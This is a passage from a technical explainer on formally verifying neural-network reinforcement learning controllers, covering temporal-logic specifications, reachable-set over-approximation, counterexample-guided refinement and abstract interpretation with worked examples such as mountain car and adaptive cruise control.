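# Qualitative formal verification of reinforcement learning controllers: counterexample-guided training and abstract interpretation

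## The control loop, the specification and the yes-or-no question

Reinforcement learning produces controllers by trial and error. A controller acts on a system, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for each action. A training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. The finished controller, or policy, is a function from the observed state of the system to an action. In most current work this function is a neural network, whose weights are very hard for a person to interpret. In formal verification, an older discipline developed around software and digital circuits, people write a mathematical model of a system, state exactly what the system must do, and try to prove that the model does it. For a trained controller, the question is whether every run of the modelled system meets the requirement. Qualitative methods return "yes" or "not shown", and some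 can also return a run that breaks the requirement.

### The closed loop

A controller and its environment form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state from which the controller computes the next action. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, describes such a loop with a set of states S, a subset S₀ of initial states, a set of actions A, a function f for the dynamics and a function π for the policy. In state s the controller outputs π(s), and the next state is f(s, π(s)). Repeating this from an initial state gives a run, or trajectory.

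Written like this, the loop has exactly one run from each initial state. With sensor errors and gusts of wind, the same initial state can lead to different runs. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore adds a disturbance to the dynamics, an unknown term that can take any value in a given set, and its next-state function returns a set of possible successors. "Every run" then covers all initial states and all sequences of disturbances.

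A standard small example is mountain car. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its state is a position p between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07. The action a is the push of the engine, positive to the right. One time step obeys

p′ = p + v

v′ = v + a − 0.0025·cos(3p)

The cosine term is the pull of gravity along the slope, which is zero at the valley floor, near p = −0.52. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) starts the car at rest between p = −0.6 and p = −0.4 and limits the engine to pushes between −0.0015 and 0.0015. Gravity is then stronger than the engine everywhere between p = −0.31 and p = 0.31, so the car has to back up the left hill first and use the momentum from rolling down.

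A car at p = 0.2 is moving with velocity 0.021 at full throttle. Its new position is 0.2 + 0.021 = 0.221. Since cos(0.6) is about 0.825, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.00206. The new velocity is 0.021 + 0.0015 − 0.00206 = 0.02044, so the car slows down even at full throttle. After one more step, it is at p = 0.2414 with velocity 0.01997.

### Averages and clean simulations

Practitioners usually judge a controller by its reward. In the version of mountain car that Ivanov and colleagues use, the car gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses up to 0.1 per step for engine use. By convention, the task counts as solved when the car averages at least 90 over 100 consecutive trials from random starting positions. Ivanov and colleagues wanted a reward of at least 90 from every starting position. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and divided the starting range into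 thirteen intervals. They proved the requirement for the twelve intervals covering −0.59 to −0.40 but not for the remaining one, and when they ran the car from p = −0.6, it earned 88. Only one random start in twenty falls in that interval, so a two-point shortfall there hardly changes the average. They guessed that few training episodes had started there.

Simulation has the same weakness, because a thousand runs test only a thousand of infinitely many starting points. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a neural network that controls a car following another car on a highway. They proved that a rule for choosing the acceleration prevents collisions on trips of any length, then searched the network's whole input space for states in which its output broke the rule. Their second, better network had completed 1,000 simulated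 runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash, but the search still found 11,059 regions of inputs for which it broke the rule.

Breaking the rule does not always lead to a collision, so they restarted the simulator from a representative point of each region. This produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car and 4,852 in ordinary simulated traffic. In 40 and 181 of these cases respectively, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which contradicted the proof. The cause was the simulator's coarse time step. With a finer step the full-braking collisions disappeared, but in almost all of these cases the network's own choice of action still led to a crash. The thousand clean runs and the 8,713 crashes involve the same network and the same braking manoeuvre. They differ only in their starting states, which were drawn at random for the clean runs and picked out by a verifier for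 the crashes.

Prebet and colleagues trained their first network using a traffic model in which the cars ahead seldom brake hard. When they made the car ahead do an emergency stop and gave the network's car the weakest braking that the specification allows, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

### One decision or a whole trajectory

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of policy verification, step-wise and multi-step.

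A step-wise check covers the network alone. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, it determines whether any input in X gives an output in Y. The survey's example is a robot that steers by laser range readings and can go forward, left or right. X contains all the readings close to "obstacle straight ahead", with some allowance for sensor noise, and the output is unsafe if "forward" gets the highest score. The check needs no model of the room or of the robot's motion, so general-purpose tools for neural networks can perform it. Even this check is NP-hard, meaning that every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

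A multi-step check verifies the control loop. Given a set of initial states and a set of collision states, it checks whether any run that starts in the first set ever enters the second. This requires the dynamics f, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. All but one of the formal methods that Marzari and colleagues tabulate are step-wise. They also find no standardized benchmarks for multi-step checks, which seems slightly too pessimistic, because Akinwande and colleagues test their tool on twelve closed-loop problems from an annual competition.

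The car at p = 0.2 shows why the difference matters. Suppose its velocity must stay above 0.02 whenever it is within 0.05 of that position. At velocity 0.021 the car complies, but two steps later, at p = 0.2414, it no longer does, even with full throttle, the best the controller could do. Inspecting the network's output at p = 0.2 would reveal no mistake, because any mistake happened earlier, in the valley, where the car failed to build up enough speed.

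A step-wise check can guarantee a property of whole trajectories if someone has first found the right condition to check. Prebet and colleagues explain this with a toy example of a car whose position p must stay positive. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. If the controller always chooses v so that p + Tv > 0, a car that starts at a positive position stays at positive positions forever. The set p > 0 is an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave once inside. The remaining question is whether the network's output satisfies p + Tv > 0 for every positive p, which concerns the network alone. The hard part is then finding the invariant. A more direct method is to propagate sets of states through the loop step by step, but *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, points out that approximation errors then compound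 from step to step and limit the result to a finite horizon.

### Writing the requirement down

A requirement such as "the car gets up the hill" has to become a formula before anyone can prove it. The formula is built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false in a given state, such as p > 0.45. A Kripke structure is a graph in which each state is labelled with the propositions true in it and has arrows to its possible successors. A model checker is a program that explores this graph exhaustively and either confirms a formula or returns a counterexample.

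Temporal logics add operators for time. The best known is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a single sequence of states, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) illustrate LTL in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* with an office robot that must keep revisiting two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and reach the break room at least once.

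The conference-room clause is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and a finite piece of a run is enough to prove a violation. The break-room clause is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite piece of a run can refute it, because the robot might still go to the break room later. Refuting it takes an endless run that avoids the break room, which in a finite graph means a path that ends in a loop. Many tools avoid this problem by setting a deadline, so that a finite run is enough to decide whether the run satisfies the property. In the mountain-car proofs of Ivanov and colleagues, for instance, the car gets up the hill within 100 to 112 steps.

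Jin and colleagues use ACTL, a logic in which every temporal operator has an A in front of it, meaning "on all paths from here", and only atomic propositions can be negated.

| Formula | What it requires of every path from the current state |
|---|---|
| AX Φ | Φ holds in the next state |
| A(Φ U Ψ) | Ψ holds at some point, and Φ holds in every state before it ("until") |
| A(Φ R Ψ) | Ψ holds up to and including the first state where Φ holds, or forever if Φ never does ("release") |
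| AG Φ | Φ holds in every state ("globally") |
| AF Φ | Φ holds in some state ("finally") |

The last two are abbreviations: G Φ is "false R Φ" and F Φ is "true U Φ".

Jin and colleagues give mountain car two properties in this notation. The first is AF(p > 0.45): whatever happens, the car eventually gets to the top. It is a liveness property. The second is a speed limit, and a lower one:

AG(|p − 0.2| < 0.05 → v > 0.02)

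Whenever the car is within 0.05 of position 0.2, it must be moving right faster than 0.02. This is a safety property, and the two-step run computed above violates it. The arrow fits into ACTL because "if P then Q" is the same as "not P, or Q", and P is atomic here. A car that never leaves the valley satisfies the second formula because it never comes near position 0.2, but the first formula excludes that car.

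Restricting the logic to "all paths" lets verifiers apply results from a simplified model to the real one. The simplified model they nearly always work on has every path of the real one and some extra ones, so a formula that holds on all its paths also holds on all the real paths. A formula of the type "there is a path on which…" can hold in the simplified model and fail in the real one, because the path might be one of the extras.

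### What a "yes" means, and what its absence means

In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add random noise to the sensors. They count a verdict as qualitative if it establishes that runs from every initial state avoid the unsafe set with probability one. A quantitative guarantee consists of proved lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe.

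To give a qualitative "yes" for a loop with infinitely many states, a tool has to handle sets of states at once. Ideally, it would compute the reachable set, which is all the states the loop can enter from the allowed starting states. For nonlinear dynamics and a neural network, this set usually has no manageable description, so the tool computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly others.

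Suppose the mountain car is somewhere between p = 0.2 and 0.22, with a velocity between 0.03 and 0.04, at full throttle. After one step, its position is between 0.23 and 0.26 and its velocity is between about 0.0294 and 0.0395. The box defined by these ranges contains every state the car can be in. It also contains states the car cannot reach, such as the corner with position 0.23 and velocity 0.0395, because that position requires a starting velocity of 0.03 and that velocity requires a starting velocity of 0.04. Tighter shapes, such as template polyhedra, whose faces are perpendicular to directions fixed in advance, can exclude some of these impossible corners but take longer to compute.

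For a safety property, comparing the computed set with the unsafe set has three possible outcomes. If the sets do not overlap, no real run reaches the unsafe set in the steps covered, and the answer is "yes". If the computed set lies wholly inside the unsafe set, the property fails. If only part of the computed set lies inside the unsafe set, that part may consist entirely of states that cannot occur, so the comparison is inconclusive. Marzari and colleagues give only the second condition, the one for a violation, in their formal definition of the reachability check for a single network.

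A method is sound if its "yes" is always true of the model. It is complete if it finds a "yes" whenever one is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "not shown" is sound. For a network in isolation, a procedure called branch and bound can also achieve completeness. The verifier splits the set of inputs into pieces, or splits on whether a particular neuron is active, and computes bounds for each piece. It keeps splitting until every piece passes or one yields a counterexample.

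Theory limits what a verifier can do for the loop as a whole. Mountain car is a hybrid system, because it follows smooth equations most of the time but switches to a different rule when position or velocity hits its limit. Ivanov and colleagues note that reachability is undecidable for nonlinear hybrid systems outside some special subclasses. This means that no algorithm can take an arbitrary system of this kind and always stop with the right answer to whether it can reach a given set of states. A verifier for the whole class must therefore sometimes return no answer, run forever or be wrong, and designers who want proofs accept one of the first two. This does not rule out a proof for a particular car with a particular network.

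Tools also return inconclusive results in practice. Akinwande and colleagues count eight problems whose specifications hold among the twelve in the competition. Their tool, CLIPPER, proved six. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools they compared it with reached a verdict on the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Akinwande and colleagues state that an inconclusive result does not imply an unsafe system.

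A missing proof does not show whether a system is safe. Jin and colleagues ran Verisig 2.0, a successor to Ivanov and colleagues' tool, on two controllers for a small benchmark called B2 to check whether the system always reaches its target. The tool returned "unknown" for both, and simulation then found 27 violations with one controller and 23 with the other. After an "unknown" result, somebody has to look for either a sharper approximation or a real violation.

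### Refinement from counterexamples

In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) turned that search into an automatic loop for ordinary programs. The loop, usually called CEGAR, starts with a crude model that takes little computation to check and adds detail only where it is needed to rule out a false alarm.

In a four-state example, the system starts in state a, state d is unsafe, and the arrows are a → b, b → b, c → d and d → d. The specification AG(not d) is true because the system moves from a to b and stays there, and no arrow leads to c.

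1. **Abstract.** Put b and c into one cell M, and draw an arrow between two cells whenever some state in the first has an arrow to some state in the second. The abstract graph has the arrows a → M, M → M, M → d and d → d.
2. **Check.** Run a model checker on the smaller graph. It returns the path a → M → d as a counterexample.
3. **Test the counterexample.** Replay the path in the original graph. The only successor of a is b, and the only successor of b is b, so the replay never gets to d. The counterexample is spurious: the path enters M at b and leaves it from c, and merging the two made that jump possible. Had the replay reached d, the loop would have ended here with a genuine violation.
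4. **Refine.** Split M into b and c, and go back to the check. In the new graph no path from a reaches d, and the answer is "yes".

On a finite graph this procedure must end, because every round splits a cell and only finitely many splits are possible. With a trained controller on a continuous state space it may never end, because a box of positions and velocities can be halved forever. The third step, checking whether a counterexample is real, also gets much harder. In the toy graph it meant following a single state, but for mountain car it means deciding whether any of the infinitely many states in the first box follows the suspicious path to its end. Jin and colleagues therefore leave this test out of Trainify and refine at every counterexample, whether or not it is real.

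## Abstract interpretation of a trained controller

Propagating sets of states through the control loop one step at a time proves safety only up to a finite horizon, but cruise controllers and balancing robots have no fixed end time. Training also gives little evidence about behaviour after long runs, because the simulator ends each episode after a fixed number of steps. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) presented what they describe as the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a dynamical system safe for unlimited time.

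Bacci and colleagues use a form of abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of sets, such as "x is between 0 and 10", instead of single values. The result of each operation must cover every value that the real operation could produce. Bacci and colleagues analyse the network after training and do not change it. The network can be trained with any algorithm, but it must choose from a finite list of actions and consist of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

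### The loop with disturbances

With disturbances, one step of the loop leads from a state x through an observation y and an action a to the next state x′:

y = g(x) + d, with d in D

a = σ(y)

x′ = f(x, a) + c, with c in C

The function g gives what perfect sensors would show, σ is the trained network and f is the dynamics. D is the set of allowed observation disturbances, or sensor errors, and C is the set of allowed control disturbances. Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), which has a longer account of the method, describes a control disturbance as a distortion of the chosen action, although the formula adds it to the next state. The loop is safe if no trajectory from the initial set X₀ enters the set B of bad states, whichever allowed disturbances occur.

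The main example is adaptive cruise control. A car called ego follows a car called lead, which drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Every tenth of a second, ego's controller either brakes or accelerates at 1 m/s². It observes the gap between the cars and ego's speed, each with an error of at most ε. B contains every state in which the gap is zero or negative. Always braking would make for poor cruise control, so one of the two reward functions also penalises the agent for straying from a target distance.

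### Growing a set until nothing new appears

The analysis needs an operation post(X) that returns a set containing every possible successor of every state in X, for all disturbances in C and D. It computes X₁ = post(X₀), then X₂ = post(X₁), and so on. After each step it checks two conditions:

- **Safe:** none of the sets X₀, …, Xₖ overlaps B.
- **Invariant:** Xₖ lies inside the union of X₀, …, Xₖ₋₁.

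If a set touches B, the procedure stops with an inconclusive answer. If both conditions hold, the loop is safe forever. Let U be the union of the earlier sets. Any state in U belongs to some Xᵢ, and its successors belong to Xᵢ₊₁, which is either one of the sets that make up U or Xₖ, which lies inside U. No trajectory can therefore leave U, which contains no bad state.

In a simple example, each step halves a number x and then adds a disturbance between −1 and 1. If x starts anywhere in X₀ = [−3, 3], its possible values after one step form the interval [−2.5, 2.5]. This interval lies inside X₀, so computing one step is enough to prove that x stays between −3 and 3 forever.

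From X₀ = [0, 3], the successors fill [−1, 2.5], then [−1.5, 2.25], then [−1.75, 2.125]. The lower end approaches −2 without reaching it, so every interval contains values that no earlier interval contained, and the procedure never stops. However, the interval [−2, 3] is an invariant that contains X₀, since its successors fill only [−2, 2.5]. Starting from [−2, 3] would give a proof after one step. Bacci and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not terminate, and this example shows that this can happen even with simple dynamics and an exact post.

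### An interval through two neurons

Computing post is hard because the successors depend on what the network does across a whole set of observations. Suppose a toy cruise controller reads the gap y in tens of metres and has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(y − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(2y − 3)

The first output is the score for braking and the second is the score for accelerating. The controller takes the action with the higher score, so it accelerates once the gap exceeds 25 metres.

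If the gap can be anywhere between 10 and 20 metres, y lies in [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. The sum y − 0.5 lies in [0.5, 1.5], and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The sum 2y − 3 lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU cuts this to [0, 1]. Braking might score as little as 0.5 and accelerating as much as 1, so an analysis based on these ranges cannot rule out either action.

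In reality the controller always brakes in this range. Braking scores 0.5 only at y = 1, where accelerating scores 0. Accelerating scores 1 only at y = 2, where braking scores 1.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it loses the relationship between their values.

Splitting the input interval recovers some of the lost precision. On [1, 1.5], braking scores at least 0.5 and accelerating scores 0. On [1.5, 1.75], braking scores at least 1 and accelerating at most 0.5. On [1.75, 2], braking scores at least 1.25 and accelerating at most 1. These three pieces are enough to prove that the controller brakes. With many inputs, the number of pieces can grow very quickly, and Bacci and colleagues handle the network by optimisation instead.

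### Boxes, octagons and templates

Boxes of states also lose the relations between variables, as the impossible corners of the mountain-car box showed. Suppose ego's position is between 0 and 10 metres and lead is always exactly 8 metres ahead, so lead's position is between 8 and 18. A box records only these two ranges, so it also contains states that cannot happen. In one, ego is at 10 and lead is at 8, which gives a gap of −2 and counts as a crash. In another, ego is at 0 and lead is at 18, which gives a gap of 18. Adding the constraint lead − ego = 8 removes both.

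*Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (2025) lists the usual families of shapes by the constraints they can express. The last column shows how each family applies to the two cars.

| Shape | What it can bound | Gap it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Interval (box) | each variable separately | −2 to 18 |
| Zone | also differences of two variables | exactly 8 |
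| Octagon | also sums of two variables | exactly 8 |
| General polyhedron | any linear combination | exactly 8 |
| Template polyhedron | linear combinations fixed in advance | exactly 8 if "lead − ego" is among them, in both signs |

To fit one of these shapes around a set X, the analyst needs to know how far X extends in a given direction δ. The support function gives this number:

ρ_X(δ) = sup { ⟨δ, x⟩ : x in X }

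The angle brackets denote the scalar product, and the supremum is the least upper bound, which is the largest value if X attains one. If a state of the two cars is the pair (ego, lead), its scalar product with the direction (−1, 1) is lead − ego, and the support function in that direction is 8. In the opposite direction, (1, −1), the support function is −8, so the gap is exactly 8.

A template is a finite set Δ of directions. The template polyhedron of X is the set of points x that satisfy ⟨δ, x⟩ ≤ ρ_X(δ) for every δ in Δ. It is the smallest polyhedron containing X whose faces are perpendicular to directions in Δ. With two variables, the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) give a box, and adding the four diagonals gives an octagon.

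More directions make the shape tighter, which can prevent the analysis from finding an invariant. Suppose both cars drive at 28 metres per second, so each moves 2.8 metres per step. An octagon fixes the gap at 8, but it also bounds ego's position, first by [0, 10], then by [2.8, 12.8], then by [5.6, 15.6]. Because the cars keep moving forward, no set ever lies inside the earlier ones. A template with only the two directions for lead − ego gives the unbounded strip of all states with gap 8. This strip is unchanged after one step, so it is an invariant.

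Bacci and colleagues observed both problems with a trained cruise controller. Boxes were so coarse that they included a gap of zero, which falsely indicated a crash. Octagons avoided the false crash but produced an endless sequence of polyhedra along the road. Their own template uses eight directions, which bound the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the ego car's acceleration from above and below. None of these directions involves a car's absolute position.

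### One step as an optimisation problem

To compute post, Bacci and colleagues split the problem by action. Some dynamics also have several cases, such as a ball in flight and a ball hitting the ground, and each case needs its own computation. The current set may itself consist of many polyhedra. For every combination of polyhedron X, action a and case of f, and for every direction δ in the template, they solve:

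maximise ⟨δ, x′⟩

subject to x in X, y = g(x) + d, σ(y) = a, x′ = f(x, a) + c, c in C, d in D

The optimal value is the support function of the successors in direction δ. The solver chooses the state x and the disturbances c and d that push the successor as far as possible in that direction. If no solution exists, the network never takes action a in X, and the analysis discards the combination. For cruise control, with two actions and eight directions, each polyhedron requires at most sixteen such problems per step. The new set is the union of the resulting polyhedra.

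With linear dynamics and with polyhedra for X, C and D, everything in this problem is linear except the network. A ReLU neuron has two linear cases, on and off, and a variable s that can be only 0 or 1 selects between them. If n is the weighted sum going into the neuron and h is its output, the constraints are:

0 ≤ h − n ≤ M·s

0 ≤ h ≤ M·(1 − s)

M is a large constant. With s = 0, the first line forces h = n and the second requires h to be at least 0, so the neuron is on. With s = 1, the second line forces h = 0 and the first requires n to lie between −M and 0, so the neuron is off. A linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and general-purpose MILP solvers exist. The cruise controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, which adds 128 whole-number variables to every problem.

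The choice of action needs no further integer variables. Action a has the highest score exactly when score(j) − score(a) ≤ 0 for every action j. If two actions tie for the highest score, both satisfy the condition and the analysis follows both.

The toy controller can accelerate with y in [1, 2] only if h₂ ≥ h₁. If the second neuron is off, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at least 0.5, so the condition fails. If it is on, the condition becomes 2y − 3 ≥ y − 0.5, which requires y to be at least 2.5, outside the interval. The program therefore rules out accelerating without splitting the interval.

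M has to exceed every value that a neuron can take. With M = 1 in the toy controller, the constraints for the first neuron have no solution for y above 1.5, because its output there exceeds 1. The solver would then leave the upper half of the interval [1, 2] out of the analysis without warning, and a "safe" verdict would not prove that the whole interval is safe. Bacci writes that M can come from bounds on the reachable states or from experiment. An experimental value supports a proof only if someone shows that it is large enough.

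Nonlinear dynamics do not fit into a linear program, so Bacci and colleagues replace the nonlinear part by a table of intervals. They put a box around the variables that occur in the nonlinear equations, halve it repeatedly until the pieces are small enough, and use interval arithmetic to bound the function on each piece. The gravity term of mountain car, −0.0025·cos(3p), can serve as an example. For positions between 0.2 and 0.4, a table with two rows is:

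| Row | Position p | Gravity term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.00206 to −0.00155 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.00155 to −0.00091 |

Each row i gets a variable ζᵢ that is 0 or 1, and the variables must add up to one less than the number of rows. Exactly one of them is therefore 0, and this marks the row in use. The constraint on the position is

0.2·(1 − ζ₁) + 0.3·(1 − ζ₂) ≤ p ≤ 0.3·(1 − ζ₁) + 0.4·(1 − ζ₂)

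and the constraint on the gravity term has the same form. Within a row, the solver may combine any position with any value of the gravity term, which again discards a correlation. Smaller rows discard less of it but add more variables.

### Three control problems

Bacci and colleagues trained agents for three problems with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They allowed up to 300 seconds per proof on a four-core computer, and the averages in the table cover only the successful proofs.

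| Problem | Shape | Agents proved safe | Average step at which the invariant was complete | Average number of polyhedra | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom template | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, errors up to 0.05 | custom template | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
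| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 s | custom template | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 s | custom template | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

In the **bouncing ball** problem, a ball bounces back from the ground with nine tenths of its speed. The agent can hit it downward with a piston, adding 4 metres per second, or do nothing. The bad state is a ball at rest on the ground. The agents trained on episodes of at most 1,000 steps, but the proofs hold for unlimited time from every starting height between 7 and 10 metres. This is the easiest of the three problems, with two state variables and smaller networks, and the standard shapes were enough for the proofs.

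For cruise control, boxes and octagons failed, either by producing a false crash or by running out of time. With the custom template, Bacci and colleagues proved 20 of 22 agents safe with exact sensors. With errors of up to 5 centimetres in the gap and 0.05 metres per second in the speed, they proved only five safe. They conclude that only a small fraction of the agents remain safe under the perturbation, but in their procedure a missing proof is inconclusive. Larger disturbances also make the computed sets larger, so some of the other 17 agents may well be safe.

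The published numbers for this problem are inconsistent with the safety proofs. Ego starts between 0 and 10 metres at 36 m/s, and lead starts between 40 and 50 metres, so the gap can be as small as 30 metres. Ego initially closes this gap at 8 m/s. Even if it brakes at 1 m/s² from the first step, it gains 32.4 metres on lead before their speeds match, and the cars collide. No controller is safe from that starting position, so a sound method could not have proved any of the 22 agents safe on this initial set. Bacci's thesis repeats these figures. Either the program used different numbers from the printed ones, or the proofs contain an error. The first seems more likely, but the exact region the proofs cover is unclear.

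In the **cart-pole** task, which has nonlinear dynamics, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. A state is bad if the pole is more than 12° from upright. Boxes and octagons over all four variables failed for every agent. The custom template is an octagon over only the pole's angle and angular velocity, which leaves the cart's position and speed unbounded. Bacci and colleagues also removed the limits on the cart's position, so the proof shows that the pole stays up but not that the cart stays on a track of finite length.

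Leaving the cart unbounded also causes a problem with M, because the network takes the cart's position and speed as inputs. Unless its weights on these inputs are zero, some neuron's value exceeds any fixed M when the cart is far enough away, and the solver then excludes that state. As described, the cart-pole proofs therefore hold only while the cart stays in the range for which M is large enough, not for the unlimited time in the paper's title.

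Shorter time steps seemed to help verification. With 0.001-second steps, the invariant was complete after 27 steps on average, compared with 100 for 0.02-second steps, and the proofs took less than half the time. The number of successful proofs differed by one agent out of six, which is very little evidence of an effect on success. Bacci and colleagues found no strong link between the reward function used in training and whether a proof succeeded.

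They also tried a simpler way to get a proof for unlimited time, which analyses the network in isolation and computes, for each action, the range of observations in which the network might choose it. The analysis of the loop then uses these ranges in place of the network. This method failed for every agent, because the analysis either was inconclusive or ran out of time. It probably failed because separate ranges for gap and speed cannot express a rule like "brake if the gap is small for this speed". The ranges for braking and accelerating then overlap widely, so the analysis has to allow accelerating in states where the network would brake.

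### Every disturbance, however unlikely

Bacci's thesis presents this work as verification under uncertainty, where uncertainty means a set of possible values. During training, Bacci and colleagues draw the disturbances from probability distributions that cover exactly the sets C and D. The proof uses only the sets, so it holds for every sequence of disturbances from them, including sequences that an opponent with full knowledge of the controller might choose.

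Suppose a distance sensor has an error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5 centimetres, independently at each step. The chance that it reads more than 4 centimetres too long fifty times in a row is 10⁻⁵⁰. If that sequence leads to a crash, the controller cannot be proved safe, although the crash will never happen in practice. Conversely, a proof for errors up to 5 centimetres does not cover an error of 6, even if errors of 6 are common.

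Qualitative verification doesn't require knowing the distribution, which is often the hardest part of a model to justify. But it can give the same inconclusive answer for a controller with a negligible risk of failure and one that fails every day. Distinguishing them requires a bound on the probability of failure, which Bacci and Parker (2022) pursued in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for controllers that choose their actions at random.

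These experiments include only sensor error. None of the three sets of equations contains a control disturbance, so the results do not show how well the method handles wind or a faulty engine.

### Later methods

Someone has to design a template for each new system. In cruise control, this meant recognising that the gap matters, not the absolute position. One template served all agents for a given problem, so retraining does not require a new one. Bacci and colleagues left the automatic choice and refinement of templates to future research. They also left open continuous actions, such as an adjustable throttle. Their specification is always "never enter B", but other researchers have since extended proofs over unlimited time to LTL formulas.

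Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, avoid templates by learning new coordinates in which a plain box is invariant. Like Bacci and colleagues, they take the controller as given, because they have in mind an authority that must certify a vendor's product. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fix a cube in the new coordinates, with every coordinate between −1 and 1.
2. Train an invertible neural network T, which translates states into the new coordinates and back. The training penalises T whenever a run that starts in the cube leaves a slightly smaller cube within three steps. Its examples come from the inside of the cube, from its surface, and from a search for the worst violations.
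3. Use α,β-CROWN, a verifier for neural networks, to prove that one step of the loop takes every point of the cube to a point of the cube.

Only the third step is a proof, and it shows that the set of all states that T maps into the cube is an invariant. If x is in this set, T(x) is in the cube. By the proof, T(x′) is also in the cube, so the next state x′ is in the set. In the original coordinates, the set can have a complicated curved shape that could not be described with a few hand-picked directions.

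Song and colleagues found invariants for all 45 controllers they tried: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for cart-pole and five for a vertical-takeoff aircraft with six state variables. They compared their method with one that normally adjusts the controller while searching for an invariant. With the controller frozen, that method found none. This is a weak baseline because freezing the controller switched off half of what the method does. Song and colleagues say that no existing method addresses exactly their problem.

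An invariant is useful only if it contains the intended starting states and excludes the bad states. For the aircraft, the invariants had at most 0.025% of the volume the experts asked for. For cart-pole, the pole's angle spans 0.632 radians in the median invariant, or about 18° to either side. This includes states beyond the 12° at which Bacci and colleagues count the pole as fallen, so the invariant would not prove their specification. Song and colleagues' model also has no disturbances. They automated the search for a shape, but their result does not replace the 2021 method for problems with given initial and bad sets and sensor errors.

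Other recent work speeds up the computation of successors, usually for a fixed number of steps. Akinwande and colleagues argue that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks. On a cruise-control problem with 50 steps, two tools based on such encodings took 12 and 111 seconds, while their tool, CLIPPER, took half a second. CLIPPER replaces each neuron with linear upper and lower bounds, which a graphics processor can compute for many cases in parallel, and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic step, which is to treat the dynamics and controller as one computation, bound its output over a box or polytope of states, and repeat from the resulting set.

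CLIPPER first computes a box for every time step, which discards the correlations between coordinates. If the boxes are too coarse for a proof, it bounds the later states by linear functions of the initial state and all disturbances so far. In the two-car example, both positions would then depend on the same initial position, and the gap would stay at 8. CLIPPER still reports its results as boxes. Akinwande and colleagues suspect this is why CORA, a competing tool with more flexible shapes, was faster on problems where the set of states rotates.

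*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which computes the states that can lead to a given set. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) makes invariance a training goal and demonstrates this for a non-convex region, using a simple system whose state is only a position and a velocity.

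Network size still limits analysis based on reachable sets. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), this analysis works for controllers with hundreds of neurons, but the computed sets become too coarse for larger ones. The networks of Bacci and colleagues are within that range, with at most 128 hidden neurons. For motion planners with millions of neurons, the 2025 paper verifies a small second controller that follows the planner's output, but not the planner itself.

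A proof can also fail because the task is impossible from some starting states, as in the printed cruise-control problem. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, study the largest set of states in which some choice of control can keep the system forever. The neural network in their work is part of the plant model. They compute one union of boxes inside this set and another that contains it. No controller can keep the system safe from a starting state outside the larger union, so neither a better template nor more training could lead to a proof for that state.

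## Checking a finished policy by refinement and bounded model checking

Bacci and colleagues relied on a person to choose the directions that matter for each system. If the state consists of whole numbers, a program can find useful distinctions itself through counterexample-guided refinement (CEGAR), without changing the trained network's weights.

### One decision at a time

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, built such a partition for ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions. They call the method policy predicate abstraction. A predicate is a linear condition on the state, such as x + y ≤ 1, and all states that make the same predicates true form one cell. The abstract graph has an arrow for action a from cell C to cell C′ if at least one state s meets three conditions:

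- s lies in C, and action a is possible in s.
- Taking a in s can lead to a state in C′.
- The network chooses a in s.

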